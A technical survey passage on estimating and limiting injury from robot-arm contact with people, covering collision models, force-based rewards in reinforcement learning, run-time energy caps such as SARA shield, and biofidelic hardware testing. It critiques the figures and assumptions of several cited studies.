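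The simulator must also model how the robot reacts after it detects a contact. *IROS2022 collision experiment data* (2022), from the Technical University of Munich, reports force measurements for several reactions, including stopping at the point of contact, going limp while the motors support only the arm's weight, and pulling back. The test device used a 60 N/mm spring and a soft pad to imitate a calf muscle. If the real robot pulls back on contact but the simulated one keeps following its planned path, the simulated clamping force will be too high, and the policy will avoid contacts that the real robot handles safely.

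When the controller's details are unknown, a model fitted to measurements can replace them. Svarny, Rustler and colleagues (2020) measured the impacts of two collaborative robots, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, and predicted the force from the robot's speed, distance from the base and height in the workspace. They needed only a limited number of measurements to fit the model. Such a model takes very little computation to evaluate during training and automatically includes the controller's behaviour, but it applies only to the robot, settings and measuring device that produced the data.

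### Rigid shapes, springs and finite elements

The simplest simulated person consists of rigid shapes, such as capsules for the limbs and a sphere for the head. From these shapes, the simulator can compute where contact occurs, how fast the surfaces approach each other and whether a body part has room to move away. The shapes add little computing time, so a developer can include them in every training episode. However, the peak contact forces the simulator computes for them depend on the solver settings.

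A more detailed model connects lumped masses with springs. The ISO collision model is the smallest example, with one mass for the robot and one for the body part. In *Collision Analysis and Safety Evaluation using a Collision Model*, Mansfeld and Haddadin built a larger model of a human body with many connected segments and compared its forces with those from real impacts on a Hybrid III dummy's forehead.

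| Robot | Simulated peak force | Measured peak force | Simulated ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm, gentlest impact | 0.89 kN | 0.18 kN | 4.9 |
| DLR lightweight arm, hardest impact | 2.54 kN | 0.73 kN | 3.5 |
| KUKA KR6, gentlest impact | 1.13 kN | 0.78 kN | 1.4 |
| KUKA KR6, hardest impact | 5.13 kN | 5.01 kN | 1.0 |

Mansfeld and Haddadin call the estimates mostly conservative. Overestimating force is acceptable when approving a robot, because it leads only to extra caution, but it is less acceptable in training because the size of the error depends on the robot. The model was accurate for hard impacts by the heavy KR6 but overestimated the force from the lightweight arm about fourfold. If reflected mass causes part of this error, the estimated difference between two poses of the same arm could also be wrong, and a policy would learn to choose the wrong pose.

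Finite-element models divide the body into thousands of small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. Car companies use them for virtual crash tests. *LS-DYNA Simulation of Robot-Dummy Crash Tests for Robot Safety Assessment* (Oberer, 2006) used the crash-simulation program LS-DYNA to model a robot of about 200 kg hitting a seated side-impact dummy. The arm swung into the side of the dummy's head at speeds from 0.09 to 0.93 m/s.

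Oberer simulated the dummy's head alone to save computing time. The peak acceleration differed from that of the full dummy by about 5%, and the shape and length of the pulse hardly changed. This supports using a free head without a neck or trunk for short, hard impacts. She compared the two simulations only with each other, so the result does not show that either matches a real collision. She also warns that the dummy model was built for car crashes and that head acceleration may not be the most harmful load in such short impacts.

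Oberer modeled the robot as a rigid body turning at constant speed. This is a reasonable simplification when a 200 kg machine hits a head, but the 4 kg arm at the table would slow from 1 m/s to about 0.5 m/s in the same collision. A finite-element study of a light arm therefore has to include the arm's dynamics.

Oberer gives no running times, but finite-element programs of this kind typically take steps of about a microsecond. Simulating 10 milliseconds of contact needs about 10,000 steps, each covering thousands of elements, while a model with two masses and a spring needs ten steps. This makes finite elements far too slow to use during training, which may involve millions of contacts. A developer could instead run the simulations beforehand and have the training code look up the results. Covering every combination of ten robot masses and ten speeds at each of the 29 Mainz points would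 take 2,900 runs. Mansfeld and Haddadin used their segmented body in a similar way, plotting the force on the forehead against robot mass and speed, with a line marking the force that breaks the bone.

### Computing harm from the state before contact

The approach speed hardly depends on the contact solver, so a developer can avoid most of these problems by calculating the harm from the moment just before contact. The training code performs the following steps for each new contact:

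1. Record the robot link, tool shape, body part and closing speed at the last step before contact.
2. Calculate the link's reflected mass from the arm's pose.
3. Check whether a surface or another robot link could trap the body part.
4. Use the two-mass formula for a blunt contact, or an injury map for a sharp one, and charge the resulting cost once.

For the free hand, this gives 198 N at both 60 and 1,000 steps per second. The rigid body shapes are then detailed enough, because the simulator supplies only positions and speeds. The tissue stiffness comes from a table, which the developer can update without changing the simulation when better data appear.

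The code has to read the speed before the solver begins to slow the arm. MuJoCo's "gap" setting makes the simulator list nearby bodies as inactive contacts before any force acts between them. At 1 m/s and 60 steps per second, the arm moves 17 mm per step, so a gap of 20 mm would list the contact at least one step before the arm touches a resting hand.

If calculating the reflected mass is inconvenient, the code can use the solver's impulse instead. For a rigid contact without rebound, the total impulse J equals μv, so the peak force in the spring model is

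$$F_{\text{peak}}=v\sqrt{\mu K}=\sqrt{K\,J\,v}$$

With an impulse of 0.52 N·s and a speed of 1 m/s, this again gives 198 N. The result doesn't depend on the time step because the formula uses the total impulse, not the average force. The method also includes any motor inertia in the simulation. But the code must count only the impulse from the impact, because further pushing by the motors would make J too large.

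Both calculations inherit the spring model's errors and omit what the motors do after contact. For sustained pressing, the developer can use the simulator's own force readings, which are reliable when the force is steady. If the controller keeps pushing during a clamped contact, as in the example at 0.25 m/s, the developer needs a model such as Herbster's or measurements from the real robot.

A single calculation also fails when the contact changes from free to clamped. Suppose the hand is 3 cm in front of a wall. The arm hits it with a peak force of 198 N, and the two move on together at about 0.87 m/s. About 35 milliseconds later, the hand reaches the wall and the arm crushes it with about 480 N, even if the motors add nothing. Code that labels the contact as free at first touch would miss this more dangerous second impact. It should check at every step whether the hand has become trapped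 and, if so, add a penalty for a new clamped impact.

The calculation leaves out other harms. A push can make someone fall or knock their hand into a hot pan, and two robot links can strike the same arm at once. A jointed human model can simulate some of these events, but it would need realistic balance and reflexes to predict a fall. For other blunt contacts, a developer can estimate the calculation's error by replaying a few hundred of the policy's hardest impacts in a spring or finite-element model that has been checked against measured forces.

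## Training with a force or injury cost, and enforcing limits at run time

A robot that takes a screw from someone's open palm can hardly avoid touching the hand, so the contact has to be gentle. *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for this task with contact force in the reward. The robot was a UR3e, a small commercial arm, with a two-finger gripper. At each step the policy receives the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and it outputs a small movement of the gripper.

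### A reward graded by force

The team set 50 N as the threshold of discomfort, about a third of the ISO slow-contact limit for the hand. They wrote separate reward formulas for contacts below and above the threshold, but both simplify to the same expression:

$$r_{\text{force}}=50-F_N\quad\text{during contact},\qquad r_{\text{force}}=0\quad\text{otherwise}$$

F_N is the force in newtons perpendicular to the hand. A touch at 10 N adds 40 points to the reward, and a touch at 90 N subtracts 40. The threshold only marks where the reward changes sign, because each extra newton lowers the reward by one point both below and above it.

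This reward is graded, but it does not follow the pain data. Raising the force from 10 to 50 N lowers the reward by 40 points, and so does raising it from 150 to 190 N. On the pain curve for the back of the hand, the first increase causes pain in fewer than 1% more people and the second in about 21% more.

The policy also earns 500 points for reaching the object. In the final version, the force term has a weight of 2, so if the force counts once per episode, a successful grasp earns 500 + 2(50 − F_N) points. This total stays positive up to 300 N. A grasp at 200 N, which would hurt more than half of people, still earns 200 points. A separate harm budget would prevent the task reward from offsetting the force penalty in this way.

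The formula also gives a gentle touch a higher reward than no touch. This makes sense for a handover, but if the task were reaching across a table, the same formula would reward the arm for brushing against people.

The team trained the policy in PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet simulator, at 60 steps per second. They modelled the hand as a flat plane with a mass of 0.5 kg. If the plane can recoil and the contact is rigid, time-step error limits the simulated impact force to about 30 N for each metre per second of approach speed, compared with up to 194 N in the ISO spring model. A simulated force of 50 N therefore does not reliably represent 50 N on a person's hand.

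In simulation, a policy trained only to reach the hand exceeded 50 N in 52% of episodes. Adding the force term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without slowing the task. Raising the weight to 2, with no other changes, made the policy overly cautious.

The final version kept the weight of 2 and added two terms for the arm's motion. One discourages abrupt changes between steps, and the other favours large steps far from the hand and small steps close to it. This version exceeded 50 N in 0.2% of episodes, with a median peak force below 10 N. The fall from 13% to 0.2% cannot be attributed to the force term alone, because the new terms train the arm to approach slowly regardless of the measured force.

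Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy with two standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) restricts each policy update and aims to keep the expected cost within a limit. SAC-Lagrangian multiplies the cost by a weight, which it raises when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers otherwise.

| Method | Task success | Mean time | Mean force | Episodes over 50 N |
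|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N | 2.41% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N | 0.20% |

ContactRL completed far more handovers than either baseline, but it exceeded the threshold at least as often as SAC-Lagrangian. The paper does not report the cost budgets used for the baselines. A badly chosen budget could explain their low success rates, so the comparison does not establish that a force reward works better than a force constraint.

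Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives a success rate of 87.7% instead of 87.17%. The paper reports one violation in 1,000 episodes, which is 0.1%, but lists the rate as 0.20%. For CPO, it lists seven violations and a rate of 2.41%. The main result still holds, since 52% is far above either violation rate for the final policy, but the figures are too unreliable for fine comparisons. A single violation in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.5%.

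Researchers used force limits in robot learning before ContactRL. Mulkana and colleagues describe a 2024 policy by Sun and colleagues for helping people dress, which predicts the force on the person and keeps the prediction within set limits. Mulkana's group doubts that the policy would transfer to handovers, because a gripper touches the palm directly, while in dressing the garment separates the robot from the person.

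### Handovers with real people

For the real robot, the team added a control barrier function, a run-time filter that checks every command and changes only those that would take the robot out of a defined safe set. Here the safe set contains all motions with a kinetic energy of at most 0.30 J. If a command from the policy would exceed this limit, the filter slows the gripper to the permitted speed without changing its direction.

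Twelve healthy volunteers each offered the robot five small objects in two hand positions, with three trials of each combination. The force perpendicular to the palm stayed below 10 N in all 360 handovers and below 7 N in 95% of them, and most peaks were under 3 N. Forces were higher with a cylinder or a screw than with a cube, and higher in the hand position that required a closer approach.

The statistical tests behind these comparisons seem to cover eight participants rather than twelve, judging by their degrees of freedom. Mulkana and colleagues do not explain the difference.

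The low forces are encouraging, but several things could have caused them. The team told the volunteers to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to help the robot finish the pickup. In 30 separate reaching trials, the robot stopped within 1 cm of the target only half the time, so it needed the help. The team also never ran the real robot with a policy trained without the force term, so it is unclear how much the force reward contributed.

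The force sensor sits between the arm and the gripper, so in a sudden impact it does not measure the part of the force on the hand that goes into slowing the gripper. This matters less for the slow contacts that the team probably recorded.

### Testing the 0.30 J cap

Mulkana and colleagues state that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 N. They used a mass of 0.93 kg, so the cap permits a speed of

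$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.30}{0.93}}\approx 0.80\ \text{m/s}$$

With the ISO values for a free hand, 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm, the reduced mass is 0.365 kg and the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}}=v_{\max}\sqrt{\mu K}=0.80\times\sqrt{0.365\times 75{,}000}\approx 133\ \text{N}$$

This is well under the ISO impact limit of 280 N but more than twice the team's own threshold. According to the pain curve, it would hurt about 22% of people.

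The team argues that a limit on energy also limits force, because force depends on how quickly momentum changes. This holds only with a minimum stopping time or a maximum stiffness, and the team gives neither. In the spring model, a cap of 0.30 J keeps the force below 50 N only if the contact stiffness is below about 11 N/mm, a seventh of the ISO value. At the ISO stiffness, the cap would have to be about 0.04 J.

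The mass is also a problem. The text gives 0.93 kg as the mass of the arm and gripper together, but the algorithm lists it as the "end effector mass", so it is most likely the gripper alone. Kirschner and colleagues searched specifically for a pose with a low reflected mass and still found 1.50 kg with a screwdriver. If the 0.93 kg leaves out the arm's inertia, the real energy at 0.80 m/s is higher than 0.30 J.

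The next table shows the effect at the permitted speed. The 2 kg and 4 kg rows are illustrations, not measurements of the UR3e.

| Reflected mass | Kinetic energy | Peak force, free hand | Peak force, clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | 0.30 J | 133 N | 212 N |
| 2 kg | 0.65 J | 149 N | 311 N |
| 4 kg | 1.29 J | 159 N | 440 N |

The missing inertia changes the force moderately if the hand is free and much more if it is resting on a table, where the force exceeds the ISO impact limit at 2 kg or more.

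The cap therefore cannot explain why the measured forces stayed below 10 N. For a mass of 0.93 kg, the spring model predicts 10 N at about 0.06 m/s, less than a tenth of the permitted speed. The arm must have reached the hand slowly, because of its training, the volunteers' cooperation or both.

### The costs that VLA training uses now

ContactRL's policy takes a few position and velocity values as input. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies have to detect danger from camera images, and they use different kinds of cost.

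SafeVLA (Zhang et al., 2025) trains a VLA policy under a cost budget in simulated homes. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists SafeVLA's hazard categories as corners, blind spots, dangerous equipment, fragile objects and critical points. These categories describe the robot's surroundings, not the load on a person's body.

Tayal and Nambi's own cost comes from a vision-language model, a model that takes in images and text and answers in text. During training, the model scores each camera frame between 0 and 1 on several questions. For two of the navigation tasks, the questions and their weights are:

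| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is the robot in contact with an obstacle now? | 5 |
| How occluded is the relevant obstacle? | 2 |
| How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The weighted scores add up to at most 19. A fitted curve converts the total into a safety margin that is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. Fitting the curve requires only one label per episode, recording whether anything unsafe happened.

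*SafeDojo* (2026) describes a system that predicts contact. A video model generates the frames that should follow from the policy's next eight actions, and a small network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The developers trained this network on simulated recordings labelled only as contact or no contact, and they acknowledge that these labels do not capture contact force.

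None of these three costs includes the force, pressure or energy applied to a human body. Two of them are graded by how near or how likely a collision is. If the arm at the table is certain to touch a hand, neither has a term that distinguishes a 5 N touch from a 300 N blow.

### What the VLA results suggest about graded costs

Tayal and Nambi tested whether a graded cost helps by replacing their image scores with a binary collision signal and keeping the rest of the method the same. "Safe success" means the robot finished the task without any violation, and "safety cost" is the average total per episode.

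| Task | Safe success, binary | Safe success, graded | Safety cost, binary | Safety cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, cluttered room | 31% | 54% | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Home robot, navigation | 65% | 68% | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Home robot, fetching | 60% | 49% | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 25% | 45% | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi conclude that the binary signal ruins performance on three of the four tasks, but the table supports this for only two. On those two, the graded cost nearly doubled safe success but also more than doubled the safety cost. This is probably because a binary signal gives no warning before a collision, so the policy learned to stay away from obstacles altogether and often failed to finish. The graded cost let it work closer to obstacles, which led to more successes and more violations.

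This result supports varying the cost before contact, but the experiment provides no evidence about grading the cost by injury. The obstacles were not people, and all the tests were in simulation.

The same paper reports that safe success was 13 percentage points higher on average than SafeVLA's, and safety cost was 57% lower. The success figure matches the published results for the five test environments, but the cost figure seems too high, since the reductions in those environments average about 47%.

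*SafeDojo*'s results against SafeVLA are mixed. With obstacles near the target object, its policy finished 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA. With obstacles further away but in the arm's path, the two policies performed about equally. *SafeDojo* also reports 70% safe success across five tasks on a real robot arm, but advises caution because there were few trials.

### Putting an injury measure into these methods

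A developer could replace either cost with a biomechanical one. *SafeDojo*'s collision recordings all come from simulation, where the arm's pose, speed and link masses are available. The developer could therefore label each collision with its transferred energy divided by the limit, and train the network to predict that ratio. The simulation would need human figures in place of the household obstacles.

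Two steps in the training would then weaken the grading. *SafeDojo* defines the cost of an attempt as the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a budget of 0.2. A light brush lasting 16 steps therefore has a cost of 1, while a violent blow lasting one step has a cost of only 1/16. A certain contact stays within the budget if it lasts no more than three steps. For an injury measure, the developer should use the highest single value instead of the average.

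The other step affects the size of the cost. The system samples 16 attempts at the same task and compares them with each other. For attempt i with reward r_i and cost c_i, the signal that changes the policy is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}-\eta\,\frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

The bars denote averages over the 16 attempts, σ_r and σ_c are the standard deviations, and η is the weight on harm. Dividing by σ_c removes the scale of the cost. If 15 attempts have zero cost and one causes harm, the fraction for the harmful attempt is √15, or about 3.9, whether its cost is 1 for a brush or 1,000 for a fracture, so the policy moves away from both equally.

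The price η does respond to the size of the cost. After each round it changes by

$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \eta+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big)$$

A fracture in one of 16 attempts would raise the average cost to 62.5 and η by about 3. But the higher η would apply to every later contact, including harmless brushes, so the policy would not learn from it that the fracture was worse. Dividing the cost by a fixed number instead of σ_c would preserve that difference in severity.

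*SafeDojo* also reports that the starting value of η mattered because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased safe success from 38% to 58%, but raising it to 0.6 reduced safe success to 26%. The method is meant to find the weight on harm automatically, but in such a short run the developer still largely sets it by hand.

Tayal and Nambi's method suits impacts better because it considers the worst moment of an episode instead of a sum. It trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate

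$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

Here ℓ(s) is the safety margin in state s, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Because of the minimum, a low margin in one state lowers the value of every state that leads to it, and later safe states cannot offset it. A natural injury margin is ℓ = 1 − E/E_max, where E is the transferred energy and E_max is the body part's limit. The margin is 1 when no energy reaches the person, 0 at the limit and negative above it.

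Training then switches between two objectives. Where the critic predicts safety, the policy learns only from the task reward, and elsewhere it learns only to become safer. On the wheeled robot, the rate of safe successes was 54% with this switching and 33% with an ordinary penalty based on the same critic.

With an injury margin, however, the switch would act like a pass-or-fail limit, because a contact just below the limit would carry no penalty. A developer who also wants to reduce pain from contacts below the limit would have to keep a graded cost there.

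### Capping speed or energy during operation

Instead of training a policy to be gentle, a developer can limit the robot while it works. The safe motion unit, which Haddadin and colleagues introduced in 2012, does this with injury maps. As Thumm and colleagues describe it, the controller repeats three steps in every control cycle:

1. It calculates the arm's reflected mass in the expected direction of contact.
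2. It looks up the highest speed the injury data allow for that mass.
3. It slows the arm if the planned speed is higher.

The method can use a fracture map, a skin-injury map or both, and it works with any policy because it acts after the policy has chosen a motion. But it assumes that the controller has the person's position, that the person is standing still and that the contact direction is known. Thumm and colleagues regard the last assumption as the main weakness.

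Their own system, SARA shield, still needs the person's position, but it allows the person to move and does not need the contact direction. It grew out of a stricter method in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) that was designed to stop the robot before a person could reach it. Both methods always keep a braking manoeuvre ready. Before each short step, the shield calculates the robot's motion for that step followed by a complete stop, then works out every position that the robot and the person could occupy in that time.

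If the robot and the person cannot come into contact, the robot takes the step. If they can, SARA shield applies its clamping test and checks the robot's kinetic energy against the matching limit. If the energy is too high, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The robot starts from a standstill and always has a checked way to stop, so the guarantee holds as long as the assumptions hold.

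Thumm and colleagues tested how much this slows a robot down. Six people each did five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while a motion-capture system recorded them. The team then simulated a pick-and-place robot among the recorded movements in 30 trials. The table shows how much of its planned path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with an unrestricted robot.

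| Rule | Progress | Provably safe under the team's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit speed to 0.25 m/s only if someone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Safe motion unit, treating every contact as clamped | 83.4% | No |
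| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

SARA shield reached 92.6%, compared with 38.5% for the fixed cap, because it uses information about the people around the robot. It slows the arm only when a harmful contact is possible, whereas the fixed cap slows it even when nobody is near. With sharp tools, SARA shield still reached 92.5%.

The benefit of distinguishing free from clamped contact is less certain. The distinction seems to raise progress from 82.3% to 92.6%, but the published energy limits for blunt tools are the same for both types of contact, so they do not by themselves explain the gain with a blunt tool. The explanation is more convincing for sharp tools, whose limits differ greatly between the two types.

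The people in the recordings also worked beside a stopped robot, so they weren't reacting to a moving arm. In a separate trial with the real robot moving, SARA shield achieved 93.7%, and the rule that stops the robot at the last moment achieved 55.9%. The robot's path ran between two points at the edges of the workspace. A robot that spends most of its time close to someone's hands would probably lose more speed.

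### The pendulum check

Thumm and colleagues also ran hardware tests of the energy limits for free contact. They set limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J and let the robot hit a pendulum 145 times, varying the pendulum's mass from 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The energy the pendulum received, calculated from the height of each swing, never exceeded the limit.

They reason that the robot's kinetic energy cannot have been higher than the pendulum's. Conservation of energy implies the opposite: the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the robot had, but it can receive less. The share it receives is

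$$\frac{E_{\text{pendulum}}}{E_{\text{robot}}}=\frac{M_R\,m\,(1+e)^2}{(M_R+m)^2}$$

where m is the pendulum's mass and e describes the rebound, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect bounce. The robot's reflected mass was 4.26 kg. With a perfect bounce, a pendulum of about the same mass would receive nearly all the robot's energy. Without any rebound, it would receive only a quarter.

The team found that the measured energy was far below the limit at higher speeds, and suggested that the bounce may not have been perfect. The check could therefore have exposed a large violation but cannot rule out a smaller one. Measuring the robot's speed just before contact with the same motion-tracking system would be a more direct test. The team's evidence for clamped contact is better because it measured the force itself.

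The guarantee also holds only if sensors locate every person within a known error and delay, the system has a map of all surfaces that could trap someone, and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s or moves into a harmful contact. The guarantee covers only the impact, so the team added a force sensor and a reaction that began within 100 milliseconds to limit sustained pressing.

### What training adds to a cap

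Thumm and Althoff argue that a penalty in the reward cannot guarantee safety, because no fixed weighting settles every conflict between safety and speed. Consistent with this, even ContactRL's best policy sometimes exceeded 50 N in simulation, and the team concluded that the policy needed a run-time filter. Designers should therefore rely on a run-time cap with the right limits to prevent severe injuries.

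Training can still improve the robot's behavior within the cap. SARA shield brakes the arm along its planned path but does not search for a better one. If the path leads the 4 kg arm towards a hand resting against a wall, a cap based on the ISO collision model slows the arm to 0.49 m/s. A trained policy could approach from a side where the hand can move away, and the same cap would allow 1.37 m/s. It could also choose a pose with lower reflected mass, or turn a sharp tool away from the person.

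A cap also limits the severity of each contact but not the number of contacts. A robot could knock someone's hand a hundred times a day without exceeding the cap, and most knocks at the ISO limit would hurt. A graded cost discourages these knocks by penalizing each one during training.

The two methods can interfere with each other if the cap is active during training. Every simulated contact then stays below the limit, so a cost on actual contacts never penalizes a severe one, and the policy may learn to command full speed at all times. If a camera later fails to detect a hand, the cap does not engage, and the arm reaches the hand at the speed the policy commanded.

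A developer can prevent this by basing the penalty on the motion the policy requested instead of the motion the cap allowed. If the policy commands the 4 kg arm to move at 1 m/s towards a clamped hand, the requested energy is 2 J, about four times the limit. The penalty is calculated from the full 2 J even though the cap slows the arm to 0.49 m/s.

Leaving the cap out of training has its own disadvantage, because the policy first operates under it on the real robot. Mulkana and colleagues added their filter after training and believe it contributed to the robot's position errors by suppressing small corrections near the target. Thumm and Althoff kept their shield active in both training and use, and report that it improved learning by preventing collisions that would have ended the episode.

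These experiments don't measure how much a harm cost adds when a good cap is already in place. ContactRL's filter tests compared one policy with and without the filter, and SARA shield's tests used a fixed motion instead of a trained policy. An experiment could measure this by running two policies under the same cap, one trained with a harm cost and one without, and comparing their speed, number of contacts and peak forces.

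### What a cap needs to know

A speed cap set without information about the person has to be low enough for the worst case. At a fixed 0.25 m/s, the 4 kg arm has 0.125 J of kinetic energy. This is a quarter of SARA shield's limit for blunt contact with a hand, so the arm is slower than it needs to be for that contact. But it is slightly above the limit for the face and six times the limit for a clamped contact with a pointed corner. To stay within all the limits, the arm could move no faster than 0.10 m/s.

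In simulation, the training cost can depend on the body part, the tool shape and the position of every wall, even if the real robot has no sensor for them. A VLA policy might then learn to slow down when its camera images show a face. But it can misjudge an unfamiliar scene, so this learned caution does not justify a higher run-time cap.

Tool shape is particularly hard to account for with VLA policies. Thumm and colleagues specified it before each test, but a robot that follows spoken or written instructions may pick up a sponge and then a pair of scissors. If the energy cap is still set for the sponge when the robot picks up the scissors, it allows about 25 times too much energy in a clamped contact between the scissors' point and a hand.

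## Checking the trained policy on real hardware

A simulator only estimates the harm a trained policy would cause. To test that estimate, a developer has to let the real robot hit something that yields like a human body and records the load. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reviews 68 studies of such measurements. It reports that ISO 10218-2:2025 requires physical tests, does not accept simulation or calculation instead, and allows simulation only to help find the points where a collision could happen.

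### Instruments

The usual device is a plate that slides on guides against a spring, with a force sensor behind the spring and a rubber or foam pad on the plate. *Collaborative Robotics* (Falco, Marvel and Norcross, 2012) described an early prototype from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that copied the stiffness of different body regions and measured both impacts and steady pressing. It was described when ISO was still drafting its contact limits and industry needed a way to test robots against them. *Test apparatus*, from the German accident insurers' research institute (IFA), describes the institute's similar device, now sold by a manufacturer under licence.

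The operator changes the spring and pad to match the body part. COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021), a protocol from an EU-funded robot-safety project, pairs a 75 N/mm spring with a firm 7 mm pad for the hand, and a 10 N/mm spring with a much softer 21 mm pad for the belly. The hand spring already matches the ISO stiffness for the hand, so adding the pad makes the device softer than the hand in the collision model. A developer who simulates the test should therefore use the combined stiffness of the spring and pad.

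A thin film on top of the pad records the pressure. COVR recommends a sensitive area of 30 to 90% of the contact area in one passage but full coverage in another. Full coverage is safer because a smaller film may miss the peak. Hartmann and colleagues report that films can still saturate in fast impacts, give widely scattered readings under cylindrical tools and fail under sharp ones.

Testing sharp tools and head impacts requires other equipment. *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices* (Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont, 2022) describes a drop test that drives tool tips into synthetic skin over ballistic gelatine. A developer can measure head acceleration with a dummy head. *A low-cost test rig for impact experiments on a dummy head* (2019) describes a rig built to estimate how badly a small robotic toy could hurt a child.

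Many robot arms have a force sensor at the wrist, but it cannot replace these instruments. The force of a blow from the elbow or forearm link doesn't pass through the wrist. In a blow from the gripper, the sensor misses the force contributed by the mass beyond it, as in ContactRL's handovers. If 1 kg of the table arm's 4 kg reflected mass lies beyond the sensor, it registers only about 149 N of the 198 N on a free hand. At 100 readings a second, it can also miss the contact altogether, as slow sampling does in a simulator.

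### Free contact on a fixed device

Operators usually bolt the device to a stiff frame. This suits clamping, but it overstates the force on a body part that can recoil. COVR corrects for this by multiplying the reading by

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{M_H}{M_H+M_R}},\qquad M_R=\frac{2\,F\,T}{\pi\,v}$$

where F is the measured peak force, T is the time from first touch to the peak, v is the impact speed and M_H is the effective body mass. The second formula infers the robot's reflected mass M_R from the measurement. Both formulas follow from the two-mass spring model.

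The converted force depends heavily on the body mass. If the 4 kg arm hits a fixed hand device at 1 m/s, the model predicts 548 N after 11.5 milliseconds, ignoring the pad. With the ISO hand mass of 0.6 kg, R is 0.36 and the converted force is 198 N. COVR's table gives the hand 5 kg, which raises R to 0.75 and the converted force to 408 N. The same reading therefore passes the ISO impact limit of 280 N with the ISO mass but fails it with COVR's. COVR's larger masses give more cautious results, but a comparison between simulation and measurement has to use the same body mass for both.

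The conversion also assumes that the robot's inertia alone causes the peak force. In COVR's worked example, a robot hits the device at 0.5 m/s and the force peaks at 313 N after 0.23 seconds, which gives an inferred robot mass of 92 kg. But a 92 kg mass would reach its peak in about 0.04 seconds against the 120 N/mm spring that the protocol lists in another example. If the figures come from a real test, the motors probably kept pushing, and their force inflated the inferred mass. The conversion then cuts the reading by 41%, compared with 4% for a 4 kg arm hitting a 50 kg body.

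A pendulum avoids the conversion because the device swings back when the robot strikes it. Hartmann and colleagues favour pendulums for free contact because they imitate human recoil better than a fixed stand and avoid the friction of linear guides. But the pulse is shorter, so signal filtering matters more. Zimmermann and colleagues describe devices that filter out frequencies above 100 Hz. By a rough calculation, such filtering lowers the peak of the 8.3-millisecond free-hand contact by about 15%, while COVR's 200 Hz filter would barely change it.

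### How well instruments and models agree

Zimmermann and colleagues struck three commercial measuring devices with a linear motor and a pendulum, and the peak forces differed by 5% on average. IFA's *Correct evaluation of collaborative robot safety* (2021) gives a typical range of 5 to 10%. Hartmann and colleagues report that a device's moving parts can make it overshoot the true peak by 10 to 25%, and that certified devices gave very different forces for identical impacts by a KUKA robot. Small differences in the stiffness of the stand also changed the results. The lower figures probably describe the devices under controlled conditions, and a developer's errors in practice will be closer to the higher ones.

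These errors matter for a cost based on pain. At 198 N, the predicted share of people who would feel pain is 55%. A 5% error in force can shift that to anywhere between 50% and 59%, and a 25% overshoot raises it to 73%. Before attributing a mismatch to the simulator, the developer should measure the device's error by striking it with a pendulum of known mass and speed.

Slides from NIST compare a simulated blow with a measured one. In the experiment, a 1.9 kg wooden impactor hit a lower leg at about 2 m/s.

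| | Measured | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 430 N | 398 N |
| Length of contact | 36 ms | 35.9 ms |
| Peak acceleration | 25 g | 23 g |
| Compression of the flesh | 25 mm | 25 mm |

The simulated force is only 7% too low, but the flesh stiffness appears to have been fitted to this same test. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model would accurately predict the force of a different blow.

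### A test procedure for a learned policy

The current test procedure is ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications — Test methods for measuring forces and pressures* (2023). It covers the instruments, the measurements and their analysis, and for impacts ISO allows either a movable device or a fixed one with a conversion. It does not explain how to find the contacts worth testing. With a conventionally programmed robot, the developer can look for them along a known path. A learned policy may take a different path each time, so the developer has to draw the test cases from simulation:

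1. Log each simulated contact with its reflected mass, closing speed, body part, tool, arm pose and freedom to move.
2. Group the contacts by body part, tool and free or clamped contact. From each group, choose the few with the highest cost and a few at random.
3. Replay the recorded arm motion on the real robot, with the real tool and payload, and place the device at the contact point. Repeat each test three times, as COVR recommends.
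4. Simulate the same test on the same device, and compare the peak force, the time to the peak and the resulting harm.
5. Correct the model, recalculate the cost of all the logged contacts and retrain the policy if it now exceeds its budget.
6. Repeat the tests after every retraining and every change of tool.

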